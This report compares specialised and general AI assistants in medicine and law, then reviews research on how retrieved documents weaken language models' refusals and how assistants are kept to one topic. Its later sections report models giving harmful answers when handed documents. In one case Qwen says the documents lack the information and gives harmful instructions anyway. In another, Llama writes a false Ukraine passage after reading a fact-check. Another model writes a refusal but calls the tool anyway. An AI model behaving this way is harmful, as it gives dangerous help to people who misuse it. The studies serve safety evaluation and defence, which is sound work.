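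OpenEvidence rarely refused to answer, and its lowest average score was 2.84, for clarity. The researchers sorted the doctors' written comments on low-scoring answers by type of complaint. OpenEvidence had 15 complaints of incomplete content (against eight for GPT-5.2), 13 of disorganisation (against one), 12 of missing safety-critical information (against four) and only four of factual error (against three). These counts are rough, because comments were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards. Still, they suggest that OpenEvidence's problems were mainly omissions and poor organisation, which vetting the sources does little to fix.

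### Criticisms of the Nature Medicine study

MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have been trained on their questions. One of the journal's anonymous reviewers raised this in the first round, and OpenEvidence later made it a large part of its public response. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, says the company chose not to train on test questions. By the time of publication, the researchers had a good reply, which was that the general models also led on the 100 real queries, which had never been public. Kucharski also points out in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the licensing exam the year before.

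The reviewer's other main objection was that OpenAI had written HealthBench, an OpenAI model had graded the answers, and an OpenAI model had come top. The researchers replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but this was only a partial fix because these are the three general models in the test. OpenEvidence complained that the benchmark also rewards style, citing an answer that lost 20% for not using a particular email header. The researchers eventually agreed with the reviewer that the doctors' scores should be the main evidence and HealthBench a supplement.

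The study also tested the clinical tools on the benchmark questions in autumn 2025 and the general models in February 2026. The delay probably made little difference, because the first version of the study used general models from 2025 and found similar gaps. GPT-5 scored 96.2% on MedQA in that version, higher than GPT-5.2 did later.

Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. It alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the rules required. His interests listed in the 2025 version include consulting for Google, which makes Gemini. The doctors graded blind, which limits how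 far any such interest could have affected their scores, but it could still have influenced which queries the team selected. UpToDate's makers complained that nobody could reproduce the test because the researchers had published only sample queries.

### OpenEvidence ahead

*Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper came out, and that they posted their results less than two weeks later. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search, on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. A group of 149 practising doctors made 1,156 comparisons, each between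 two anonymous answers to a question in the doctor's own specialty. They judged which answer was more accurate, more useful, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete.

The main measure is the win difference:

$$\text{win difference}=\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}.$$

Suppose doctors compare a tool's answers with a rival's on 20 questions. They judge the tool more accurate on nine, the rival more accurate on four, and the two equal on seven. The tool's win difference is $(9-4)/20$, or 25 percentage points. Five wins, no losses and 15 ties would give the same figure. The win difference doesn't measure how often either system was wrong, because all 40 answers could be correct, with some more precise than others, or all 40 could contain errors.

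OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 24.7 points, averaged over its three rivals.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality | Ease of verification | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7 | 29.6 | 38.8 | 26.2 | 30.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 | −8.6 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | 3.5 | −2.7 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 | −18.0 | −30.2 |

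This is a clear lead, but many of the preferences behind it were mild. When the researchers counted only the comparisons in which a doctor called one answer "much better", OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points. Doctors judged OpenEvidence more accurate than Claude in 38% of comparisons, and in the rest they either saw no difference or preferred Claude.

Length affected the ratings too. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer. Length may explain part of GPT-5.5's poor results, but it doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead, because OpenEvidence was still 17.2 points ahead when its answer was shorter.

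The doctors typically spent about two minutes on a comparison, in which a specialist could spot a wrong dose but could hardly look up the sources. In the main analysis the doctors didn't see the citations, so their ratings of source quality must have depended on what the text mentioned. A smaller group that saw citations preferred OpenEvidence by wider margins, 35.7 points on accuracy and 59.3 on source quality. The citations may have revealed which system wrote an answer, so the researchers treated this result as secondary.

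OpenEvidence's role in the study is a concern. The company helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the survey to 12,000 doctors and paid the 1.2% who completed it. Doctors who respond to an email from OpenEvidence may well like the kind of answer it gives. Those with OpenEvidence accounts favoured it by 33.8 points on accuracy, but those without accounts still favoured it by 22.6.

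None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. Feng ran the statistics without knowing which system was which, following a plan written in advance, and the team published the questions, answers, ratings and code. These are good safeguards for the analysis, but another set of questions or doctors might have given a different result.

### Why the results differ

Each study took its real queries from people who were already using the kind of product that won. The NYU clinicians had asked GPT their questions, while the doctors in the other study had asked OpenEvidence. People learn what a tool does well and ask it more questions of that kind, so each set of questions probably favoured the kind of product it came from. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU queries were short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer. That may be true of the full set, but the 20 examples that Feng and colleagues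 print are all a single sentence or less, such as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model on that benchmark. In Feng and colleagues' smaller sample of 187 HealthBench questions, doctors preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy by a win difference of 14.1 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies, and it did better than OpenEvidence in the first and worse in the second.

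One study used a panel of AI models to grade answers against HealthBench's criteria, while the other had specialists choose between pairs of answers. Feng and colleagues also had the three general models repeat the doctors' comparisons. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Rankings from a panel of all three models had an average correlation of −0.07 with the doctors' rankings, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), which is a reason to distrust AI panels on close comparisons. But the AI judges generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, so bias towards general models does not fully explain why OpenEvidence did so badly on HealthBench at NYU.

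The way the researchers collected the answers may have affected the results. The NYU team had no programming access to the clinical tools and typed every query into a web page. Feng and colleagues obtained OpenEvidence's answers directly through its programming interface, because copying from the web page can cut off text or spoil the formatting. OpenEvidence's worst score at NYU was for clarity, with many complaints about disorganised answers, and copying could have caused some of these problems. The company may also have improved the product between February and June. Giving both sets of answers to the same doctors could test these explanations fairly cheaply.

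Until then, neither study justifies a general claim that specialised tools are either more accurate or less accurate than general models. A hospital would learn more from a blind comparison on its own doctors' questions, including those they now take to other tools.

### Potential harm and actual patients

Neither study followed any patients. The NYU doctors flagged answers that seemed harmful and found no significant difference between systems, but 100 queries are only enough to detect a large difference. If one system gave three dangerous answers and another gave nine, the difference would not be statistically significant on a standard test.

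*First, do NOHARM* (2025) examines potential harm with a larger benchmark. Researchers from the ARISE network collected real consultations that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), the benchmark has 1,100 tasks and 12,747 expert annotations, and errors of omission accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Staying faithful to the documents does little to prevent omissions, such as failing to recommend an urgent test.

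An update from July 2026 included four clinical assistants, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. Palmer reports that their answers could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The test was designed to measure danger, and its results are the best evidence so far that a specialised medical product can be safer.

The result covers only companies that agreed to take part, and UpToDate's makers did not give the researchers access. The participating companies had seen their own results from an earlier test of 100 questions, and the researchers had published sample cases and the grading rubric, so a company could have adjusted its product before the final test. In the original version, a specialised product had beaten the best general model only narrowly. None of this shows that any company adjusted its product, and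 reducing dangerous omissions in response to a test would still be useful.

Patient care also depends on how doctors use an assistant's answers. In a randomised trial within the same study, 101 generalist physicians worked on the cases using GPT-5.4, conventional resources or a tool of their choice. Those using AI did better, but they often ignored good advice. Kucharski describes a more worrying result from Kenyan clinics, where clinicians using an AI system ignored just over 60% of its suggested edits to their documentation. When they acted on a suggestion, they were more likely to adopt a harmful one than a beneficial one. If that is common, a small difference in accuracy between two products may matter less than whether doctors can tell good answers from bad ones.

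### Legal research

In law the differences are smaller, and they lie mainly in the citations. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a report from a company that evaluates AI products, compared ChatGPT with three specialised legal research tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. The test used 200 questions from law firms, and the products answered them in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The overall score was

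$$0.5\times\text{accuracy}+0.4\times\text{authoritativeness}+0.1\times\text{appropriateness},$$

where authoritativeness means citing relevant and valid law, and appropriateness means that the answer is clear enough to send to a colleague or client.

The specialised tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. A group of lawyers working without AI scored 71%, according to Legal Tech Monitor. On authoritativeness, the specialised tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT 70%, which gives the specialised tools a lead of $0.4\times 6=2.4$ points in the overall score. A lawyer would therefore get better citations from the specialised tools, but probably not more correct answers. ChatGPT cited better sources than the others in one category, questions that needed the latest information. Vals AI attributes this to ChatGPT's web search, since legal tools often search only their own databases.

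Graders sometimes gave ChatGPT partial marks for behaviour that a source restriction is supposed to prevent. When it couldn't find a particular judgment or law, it said so and then answered from memory. That may help an experienced lawyer who reads the warning, but a firm that bought a restricted tool to avoid unsupported answers would want the tool to stop after saying it couldn't find the source.

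The best-known products are missing from Vals AI's test. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, whose tools did poorly in the Stanford study, chose not to take part. A third large company, vLex, withdrew before publication, as the rules allowed. Letting companies withdraw probably raises the average for specialised tools, because those that expect a bad result can leave. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. The version of ChatGPT tested is now well over a year old.

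Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested the work people produce with such tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed six tasks, such as writing a legal memo or analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with vLex's RAG tool Vincent AI, and two with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering (Law Quadrangle, 2025).

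Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity in five of the six tasks. The working paper of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports significant productivity gains of about 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview, so neither had a clear advantage in speed. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but introduced some hallucinations, while those using Vincent had about as many hallucinations as students who didn't use AI.

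This result supports restricting sources, but the two products differ in more than their access to legal documents, and both date from 2024. vLex and OpenAI supplied the products free but did not fund the trial. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest combining legal retrieval with a reasoning model. The choice between retrieval and reasoning has largely disappeared since the trial, because general models now commonly reason and search together. In a later trial that Schwarcz co-authored, recent tools produced better work than the earlier ones, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

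### Whether specialisation still pays

General models improve every few months, but a specialised product that runs on one can improve too, once its makers switch to the new version. Suppose the company's own search, corpus and instructions add $w$ points to the score of whatever model it uses. General models gain $r$ points a month, and the product runs on a model that is $d$ months behind the newest. It stays ahead of the newest general model as long as

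$$w>rd.$$

If specialisation adds five points and general models gain half a point a month, the company has ten months to switch. In the *Peer Review File*, the NYU researchers accept that curated retrieval and specialised tuning may become more valuable if general models improve more slowly (a smaller $r$). But $w$ may also shrink, because a model that can find and read the right guideline by itself gains less from a company finding it in advance. OpenEvidence and UpToDate don't disclose which models they use, so outsiders can't estimate either $w$ or $d$ for them.

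A study from September 2026 gives some idea of how quickly a specialised assistant's lead can narrow. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested Doctorina, a medical assistant for patients, on 150 invented consultations in Polish. Doctorina is specialised but not source-restricted. It coordinates several language models, with detailed instructions for each stage of a consultation. It gave the right main diagnosis in 82.0% of cases, compared with 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general model in both June studies. Newer general models came closer, with 70.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 78.7% for Kimi K3. The gap between Doctorina and Kimi K3 could be due to chance.

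For initial treatment, Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Doctorina, 86.6 to 83.7 out of 100, and its lead grew to 8.3 points with a second run of Doctorina. Doctorina's company led the study, so any bias would presumably favour its product. AI companies have already released stronger general models than those in the study.

A specialised assistant may keep an advantage in sourcing longer than a lead in accuracy, because the company controls the corpus whichever model it uses. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and found no confirmed fabrications. They did not test whether the cited papers supported the claims.

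Some doctors already use specialised and general models for different questions. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical research and education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases.

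## Harmful requests when documents are supplied

Tests of accuracy are based on the assumption that the user has a good reason for asking, but some users don't. For example, someone might ask the hospital's leaflet assistant how to sedate another person without their noticing, and a full and accurate answer would be the worst response.

Researchers have put harmful questions to the same model with and without documents and counted the harmful answers. In several of these experiments, the model gave more harmful answers with documents, sometimes even when the documents were harmless. These results cast doubt on whether the leaflets would help here too, even though they contain no advice on drugging people and the assistant is instructed to use nothing else.

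### Unwilling or unable

Suppose someone asks an assistant that answers from a set of leaflets how to drug another person. The assistant might refuse because the request is harmful. It might instead reply that the leaflets don't cover the subject, which also reveals nothing dangerous, but only because the search found nothing useful. Many safety tests would count both replies as safe.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) gives an example from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. When asked about a method of killing people, Phi-4 declined and suggested where to find support. When the same question came with documents about gardening, its reply was only that the documents didn't mention the subject. This second kind of reply does nothing to discourage the person. It is also more fragile than a refusal. In a hospital's assistant, for example, it could turn into a harmful answer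 if the hospital added a pharmacology textbook to the corpus, or if the model answered from what it learned in training.

Inability can also make a weak model look safe. An and colleagues found that documents barely changed the safety of Gemma-7B, a small Google model. But when they gave it 445 harmless questions with passages that contained the answers, it often failed to find them, getting 42.5% right and declining to answer 22.2%. The other ten models in the study got at least 63% right and declined fewer than 5%.

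The same confusion arises when a model works in a language it knows poorly. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, had four small models respond to harmful requests in Chinese or Hindi. An automated audit of the harmless responses classed only 40% as genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model cited language difficulties or produced unusable output.

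Restricting an assistant to supplied sources is partly intended to make it unable to answer some requests. This protects against harmful requests as long as the corpus lacks the answer and the model keeps to the corpus.

### Eleven models and Wikipedia

In their main experiment, An and colleagues tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions covering 16 kinds of risk, from malware to political campaigning. Each model answered without documents, then with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those. In a third version, the model could also use its own knowledge. Llama Guard 2, a classification model from Meta, labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

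Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe when given documents. Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. With documents, its unsafe answers spread from seven of the 16 categories to all of them.

Telling the models to use only the documents made almost no difference to their safety compared with letting them use their own knowledge too. A company that restricts sources mainly through such an instruction may therefore gain little from it.

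| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Unsafe documents | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |

The table gives the share of answers that were unsafe. An obvious explanation for the increase would be that Wikipedia contains some dangerous material. The researchers therefore had two AI judges check the paragraphs, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both judges flagged any one of them. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, mostly because of articles about malware. The other 94.7% were harmless. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is therefore

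$$0.947\times 7.9\%+0.053\times 31.5\%\approx 7.5\%+1.7\%\approx 9.2\%.$$

The same calculation gives the last column for the other models. Unsafe documents were much more dangerous than harmless ones, but they came up so rarely that about 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed harmless documents. Perfect vetting of the corpus, with every unsafe set of documents replaced by a harmless one, would have lowered the model's rate of unsafe answers only to 7.9%, removing about a seventh of the increase.

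An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed harmless documents and noticed two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless text to harmful use. For example, it turned a document about why people deny climate change, and how to respond to them, into material for a speech promoting denial. In other answers the model added harmful details from its own memory, despite the instruction to use only the documents. (A model that had never learned those details could not have added them.)

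An and colleagues acknowledge that some of the answers counted as "unsafe" would be acceptable in a specialised product. The 16 categories include the unauthorised practice of law and tailored financial advice, but a legal research tool is meant to answer legal questions from statutes. They also found that documents helped in one respect. Attacks they had optimised to break down Llama-3-8B's refusals without documents mostly failed once documents were present, although attacks optimised with documents in place did better.

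### Documents with and without the answer

An and colleagues used whatever documents their search returned, so the documents differed between questions in several ways at once. In September 2026, Indira Saravanan and Fraser controlled for this by choosing the documents themselves. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions whose answers appear in particular Wikipedia articles, and put 346 of these questions to five open models. Each question came with no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless documents.

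| Model | No documents | Answer present | On topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures show how often each model correctly answered a question it should have refused. All five did so far more often when the supplied documents contained the answer. A publisher who vets documents for accuracy will still keep plenty of information that someone could misuse, even from a respectable source like Wikipedia. The Ministral and Qwen models also gave more harmful responses about suicide and self-harm when the documents contained the answer, which would concern hospitals.

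The on-topic documents best test An and colleagues' claim about harmless text. The researchers used a separate measure here, which counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three AI judges flagged it. With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers about as often as they had without documents, or less often. Phi-4 gave them slightly more often, though still very rarely, and only Qwen showed a clear increase. In one case, Qwen refused outright without documents, but with the on-topic ones it said that they lacked the information and then gave harmful instructions anyway.

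Harmless documents can lead a model to reveal information it would otherwise withhold, but in this experiment they clearly did so in only one of five models.

The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests for harmful content and for legal or medical advice. To answer each of their questions, a model must know a particular fact from a particular article. A model can write a misleading speech without such a fact, and the climate speech suggests that harmless text is easiest to misuse in that kind of task.

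Random documents produced the safest behaviour in every model. This counts against the idea that a long prompt alone is enough to disrupt safety training. But part of the improvement came from the models being unable to help, since they more often said they couldn't find the information.

An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. That held for Phi-4 and Llama, the two safest models with and without documents. But Qwen was the third safest without documents and the least safe when the documents were on topic or contained the answer, so a buyer who saw only its ordinary safety score would have been misled.

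### Articles that argue against the harm

A web page can be relevant to a harmful request because it warns against the harmful act. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, collected 1,405 web pages related to 320 harmful requests and sorted them from pages that opposed the harmful act to pages that enabled it. Eight open models then fetched a page and responded to the request. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

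The average score was 1.80 without any page and 2.91 with a page that enabled the harm. A page that opposed the harm also raised the average, to 2.25. Opposing pages raised the score in seven of the eight models, though the increase was statistically reliable in only five. With pages on unrelated subjects, the average was 1.72, which agrees with the result for random documents in *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

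Llama-3.1-8B refused to rewrite part of a Wikipedia article to support a false claim about the war in Ukraine. But after fetching a fact-check that debunked the claim, it wrote the false passage, with reference numbers that didn't appear in the fact-check. This should interest newsrooms, because a newspaper's archive contains many articles that debunk false claims.

The harmful details seem to come mostly from the model's memory. In harmful responses from two Qwen models, around 90% of the three-word sequences did not appear in the supplied page. The researchers also rewrote pages to replace the words that identified the harmful topic, but kept the warnings. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the estimated probability of opening with a refusal was 83% without a page, 18% with the original page and 65% with the rewritten one. The page's topic apparently affected refusals more than its stance on that topic did.

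These models fetched the page after reading the harmful request, whereas in ordinary RAG, software pastes the text into the prompt. Pasting was somewhat safer in the same study. The average score over all the on-topic pages was 2.66 when the model fetched the page and 2.47 when the researchers pasted it in, both well above 1.80.

### Wikipedia against the open web

All of this compares documents with no documents. A company selling a restricted assistant would prefer a comparison with an assistant that searches the whole web. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested both, using GPT-4o-mini and four small open models. Averaging their five models gives these refusal rates for two sets of harmful prompts:

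| | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 97% | 80% | 78% |
| Second set | 84% | 63% | 61% |

The models refused about two percentage points more often when searching only Wikipedia than when searching the open web, a difference that could easily be chance. With a different web-searching program, they refused 83% of the first set of prompts, more than with Wikipedia. Yu and colleagues describe a consistent decline as access broadens, but for these prompts nearly all of the decline occurred between no retrieval and Wikipedia.

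In the model examined more closely, retrieving a single document reduced refusals, and retrieving more made little further difference. With Wikipedia as the source, adding instructions to consider ethics and safety before searching and before answering raised the average refusal rate on the second set from 63% to 72%, about halfway back to the rate without retrieval.

The later experiments with random and off-topic documents make it unlikely that retrieved text weakens a model's safety whatever the text contains, as Yu and colleagues suggest it does. Their search results were presumably related to the prompts, so the team could not separate the effect of having documents from the effect of having relevant ones.

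### Why safety training may not carry over

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests largely with plain chat questions. In RAG, the model instead has to find what is relevant in some passages and summarise it, and An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't fully apply to this task. Relevant passages may also make a topic look legitimate, and once the model starts to answer, it draws on everything it learned in training to be helpful.

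If this is right, safety training that includes searching should fix much of the problem. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested such training, starting with Qwen-2.5-7B. Given 313 harmful requests, the model responded harmfully to 14% on its own, 51% when software automatically added Wikipedia documents, and 27% when it could choose whether to search. Further training to answer ordinary questions correctly raised the searching version's rate to 36%.

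The researchers then repeated that training with harmful requests mixed in, rewarding safe and helpful responses and penalising unsafe search queries. Harmful responses fell from 36% to 0.2%, and the model answered ordinary questions about as accurately as before. Filtering unsafe documents out of the search results without this training lowered the rate only to 35%. The training produced a proportionally smaller reduction in a model less than half the size, from 64% to 15%.

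After the safety training, the model searched in response to only 5% of these harmful requests, compared with 69% before, so some of its safety came from not looking anything up. A source-restricted product whose software searches before the model sees the question would lose that part of the benefit.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found that training on plain refusals made some small models less likely to fetch a page for a harmful request. But in about a third of the harmful fetches across seven open models, the model wrote a refusal and called the tool anyway. This does little damage with a search tool, but it would matter more with a tool that could order a prescription.

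Withholding the page didn't always help either. Mistral-7B fetched pages for only 8% of the harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers without a page to 59.5% of all requests.

### Stronger models and professional documents

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and many are old. The stronger ones generally did better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed in An and colleagues' study. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, pages that opposed the harm raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, excluding requests for copyrighted text. But they raised the scores of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61.

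*Disentangling Language Effects* tested some newer commercial models on pages that directly enabled the harm. In English, Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% of the harmful requests and gave a harmful answer in 44% of those cases, or about 9% of all harmful requests. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 40%, 74% and 29%. These rates are high partly because the researchers picked the worst pages, and about a quarter of the requests were for copyrighted text. The study also had no condition without a page to fetch, so it doesn't measure how much the pages added to these rates.

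AI companies have since replaced all these commercial models with stronger ones. Independent researchers may also avoid testing commercial models because they could be banned for it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser feared this and used only open models, since their questions would have broken the commercial providers' terms of service.

All these experiments used Wikipedia or the open web, so a further gap in the evidence is how models behave with a narrow collection of documents. A collection of medicine leaflets might be safer for many questions. If someone asked the hospital's assistant about explosives, the search could return only irrelevant leaflets, much like the random documents that produced the safest behaviour. A relevance threshold like The Washington Post's could stop the request before it reached the model. But a harmful question about medicines would bring up relevant leaflets,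 so the assistant may be least safe on the subject it covers.

### Judges and filters

AI judges graded the answers in all these studies, and people checked samples in most of them. The AI judges often disagreed. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect. One judge flagged 4% of the answers about cyberattacks, while the other two flagged 24% and 22%. The broad pattern across conditions was similar for each judge, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single rate.

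Companies use the same kind of model to filter out harmful questions and answers. Retrieved documents can cause errors in these filters too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on more than 6,000 harmful questions. Adding harmless Wikipedia passages changed the verdict on 11% of the questions and 8% of the answers. Most of the changes to question verdicts were from right to wrong, as were 64% of the changes in a sample of answer verdicts.

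A developer can avoid much of this by showing the filter the question and the answer without the documents. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, the filter Llama Guard 3 flagged 97% of harmful requests when it saw only the request, but 86% when it also saw the page. Using it to check answers against the original request cut harmful answers from 46% to 5% for models that had fetched a page and from 25% to 4% for models without one, which closed most of the gap between them.

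The hospital could add such a filter to its leaflet assistant, and a general chatbot can use one just as well. The filter relies heavily on recognising harmful requests, so it would help least when a harmful request sounds like an ordinary patient's question.

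## Keeping a general model to one subject

A company can have its assistant recognise one subject and decline everything else, instead of trying to recognise every harmful request. This is different from restricting the assistant's sources. Suppose one assistant answers any question, but only from an approved encyclopedia, and another answers only tax questions, but from any source, including its memory and the web. If a user asks for the boiling point of mercury, the encyclopedia assistant looks it up and the tax assistant declines. If the user asks about a tax relief that the government changed last week, the encyclopedia assistant should report that it found nothing. The tax assistant will try to answer, and will probably be wrong if it relies on an old blog post.

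The encyclopedia assistant has a source restriction. The tax assistant has a topic restriction, which does nothing to make its answers better.

Some products restrict both the topics an assistant handles and the sources it answers from. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. A language model first labels each message as on-topic or off-topic. It accepts greetings and questions about submissions, data formats and structural biology methods, and rejects sales pitches, job applications and spam. The software searches the documentation only after a message passes this check. The prompt instructs the model to indicate when the passages it receives don't contain the answer, so a scientist's question can pass the topic check and still go unanswered.

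### Instructions and separate filters

The easiest way to restrict a model to one topic is to add a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. This doesn't change the model itself. When this works, it is because AI companies train their models to rank instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic tells Claude to generally give the businesses that build on it more trust than the people who use their products. If a tax firm's prompt rules out poetry and a customer asks for a poem, the model should follow the firm's instruction.

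Small models often failed to follow instructions to stay within a set scope. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) tested Mistral-7B with only a prompt telling it to accept certain kinds of task and refuse all others. The model refused between 28% and 70% of the unwanted requests, depending on the tasks. Stronger models did much better. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024), GPT-4o caught 97% of off-topic prompts with only an instruction.

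Chua and his co-authors, two of them at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, were testing an alternative, which is to put a separate classifier in front of the model. The classifier reads the system prompt $S$ and the user's message $U$ and estimates the probability that $U$ is off-topic:

$$p = P(\text{off-topic}\mid S,U).$$

If $p$ exceeds a threshold, the software refuses and doesn't pass the message to the main model. Because the classifier's input also includes the system prompt, the same classifier can work for both a tax assistant and a hospital assistant. The researchers had no data from real users, so they used GPT-4o to write system prompts with on-topic and off-topic messages.

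The best classifier caught 99% of the off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. For GPT-4o with an instruction, 94% of flagged messages were off-topic. If half the test messages were off-topic, as in the full dataset, GPT-4o wrongly refused about 6% of on-topic messages and the classifier about 1%. However, GPT-4o also wrote the test messages, which are tidier than the ones real customers write.

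OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* describes a similar check that uses a large model as the classifier. The developer describes the business in a sentence or two and chooses the threshold, which is 0.7 in the example. A lower threshold blocks more off-topic messages but also more on-topic ones.

Topic classifiers also seem good at blocking harmful requests. Chua and colleagues took harmful prompts from three existing collections and paired each with a randomly chosen system prompt. One of their classifiers flagged 99%, 97% and 86% of the prompts in these collections as off-topic. This is useful for a tax assistant, which has no reason to discuss explosives. But because the pairing was random, few of the harmful prompts can have matched the assistant's subject. The results are therefore little evidence of how well classifiers block harmful requests that are on-topic, like the one about sedation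 put to the hospital's leaflet assistant.

### Training the model to refuse

Developers can also train the model itself, most simply by fine-tuning it on examples in which it answers on-topic questions and refuses the rest. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) did this with conversations that wander off the subject. The trained models were much better at spotting off-topic turns, even in subjects they hadn't trained on, although they still missed carefully written distractions.

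Yunis and colleagues compared fine-tuning with several other methods. In one experiment, they wanted Mistral-7B to accept six kinds of language task, including summarising and judging sentiment. All its training examples of requests to refuse were mathematics or programming. They then tested it on other kinds of request.

| Method | Wanted requests refused | Unwanted requests refused (kinds in training) | Unwanted requests refused (other kinds) |
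|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse mathematics and programming, but this did not generalise to other unwanted requests, on which fine-tuning did worse than the prompt alone. When the researchers used more varied examples of what to refuse, fine-tuning generally gave the best results. Preference training shows the model a good and a bad response to each request and rewards it for favouring the good one.

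Circuit breakers work on the model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Let $h(x)$ be the original state for a request $x$, and $h'(x)$ the state after training. The training minimises a weighted sum of two terms, one for wanted requests $x_a$ and one for unwanted requests $x_r$:

$$\|h(x_a)-h'(x_a)\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\{0,\cos(h(x_r),h'(x_r))\}.$$

The term for wanted requests keeps their states unchanged. The term for unwanted requests falls to zero once the new state is at right angles to the old one, a shift that disrupts the answer the model would have given. The aim is to stop a tax assistant from writing poems, not to delete its ability to write them.

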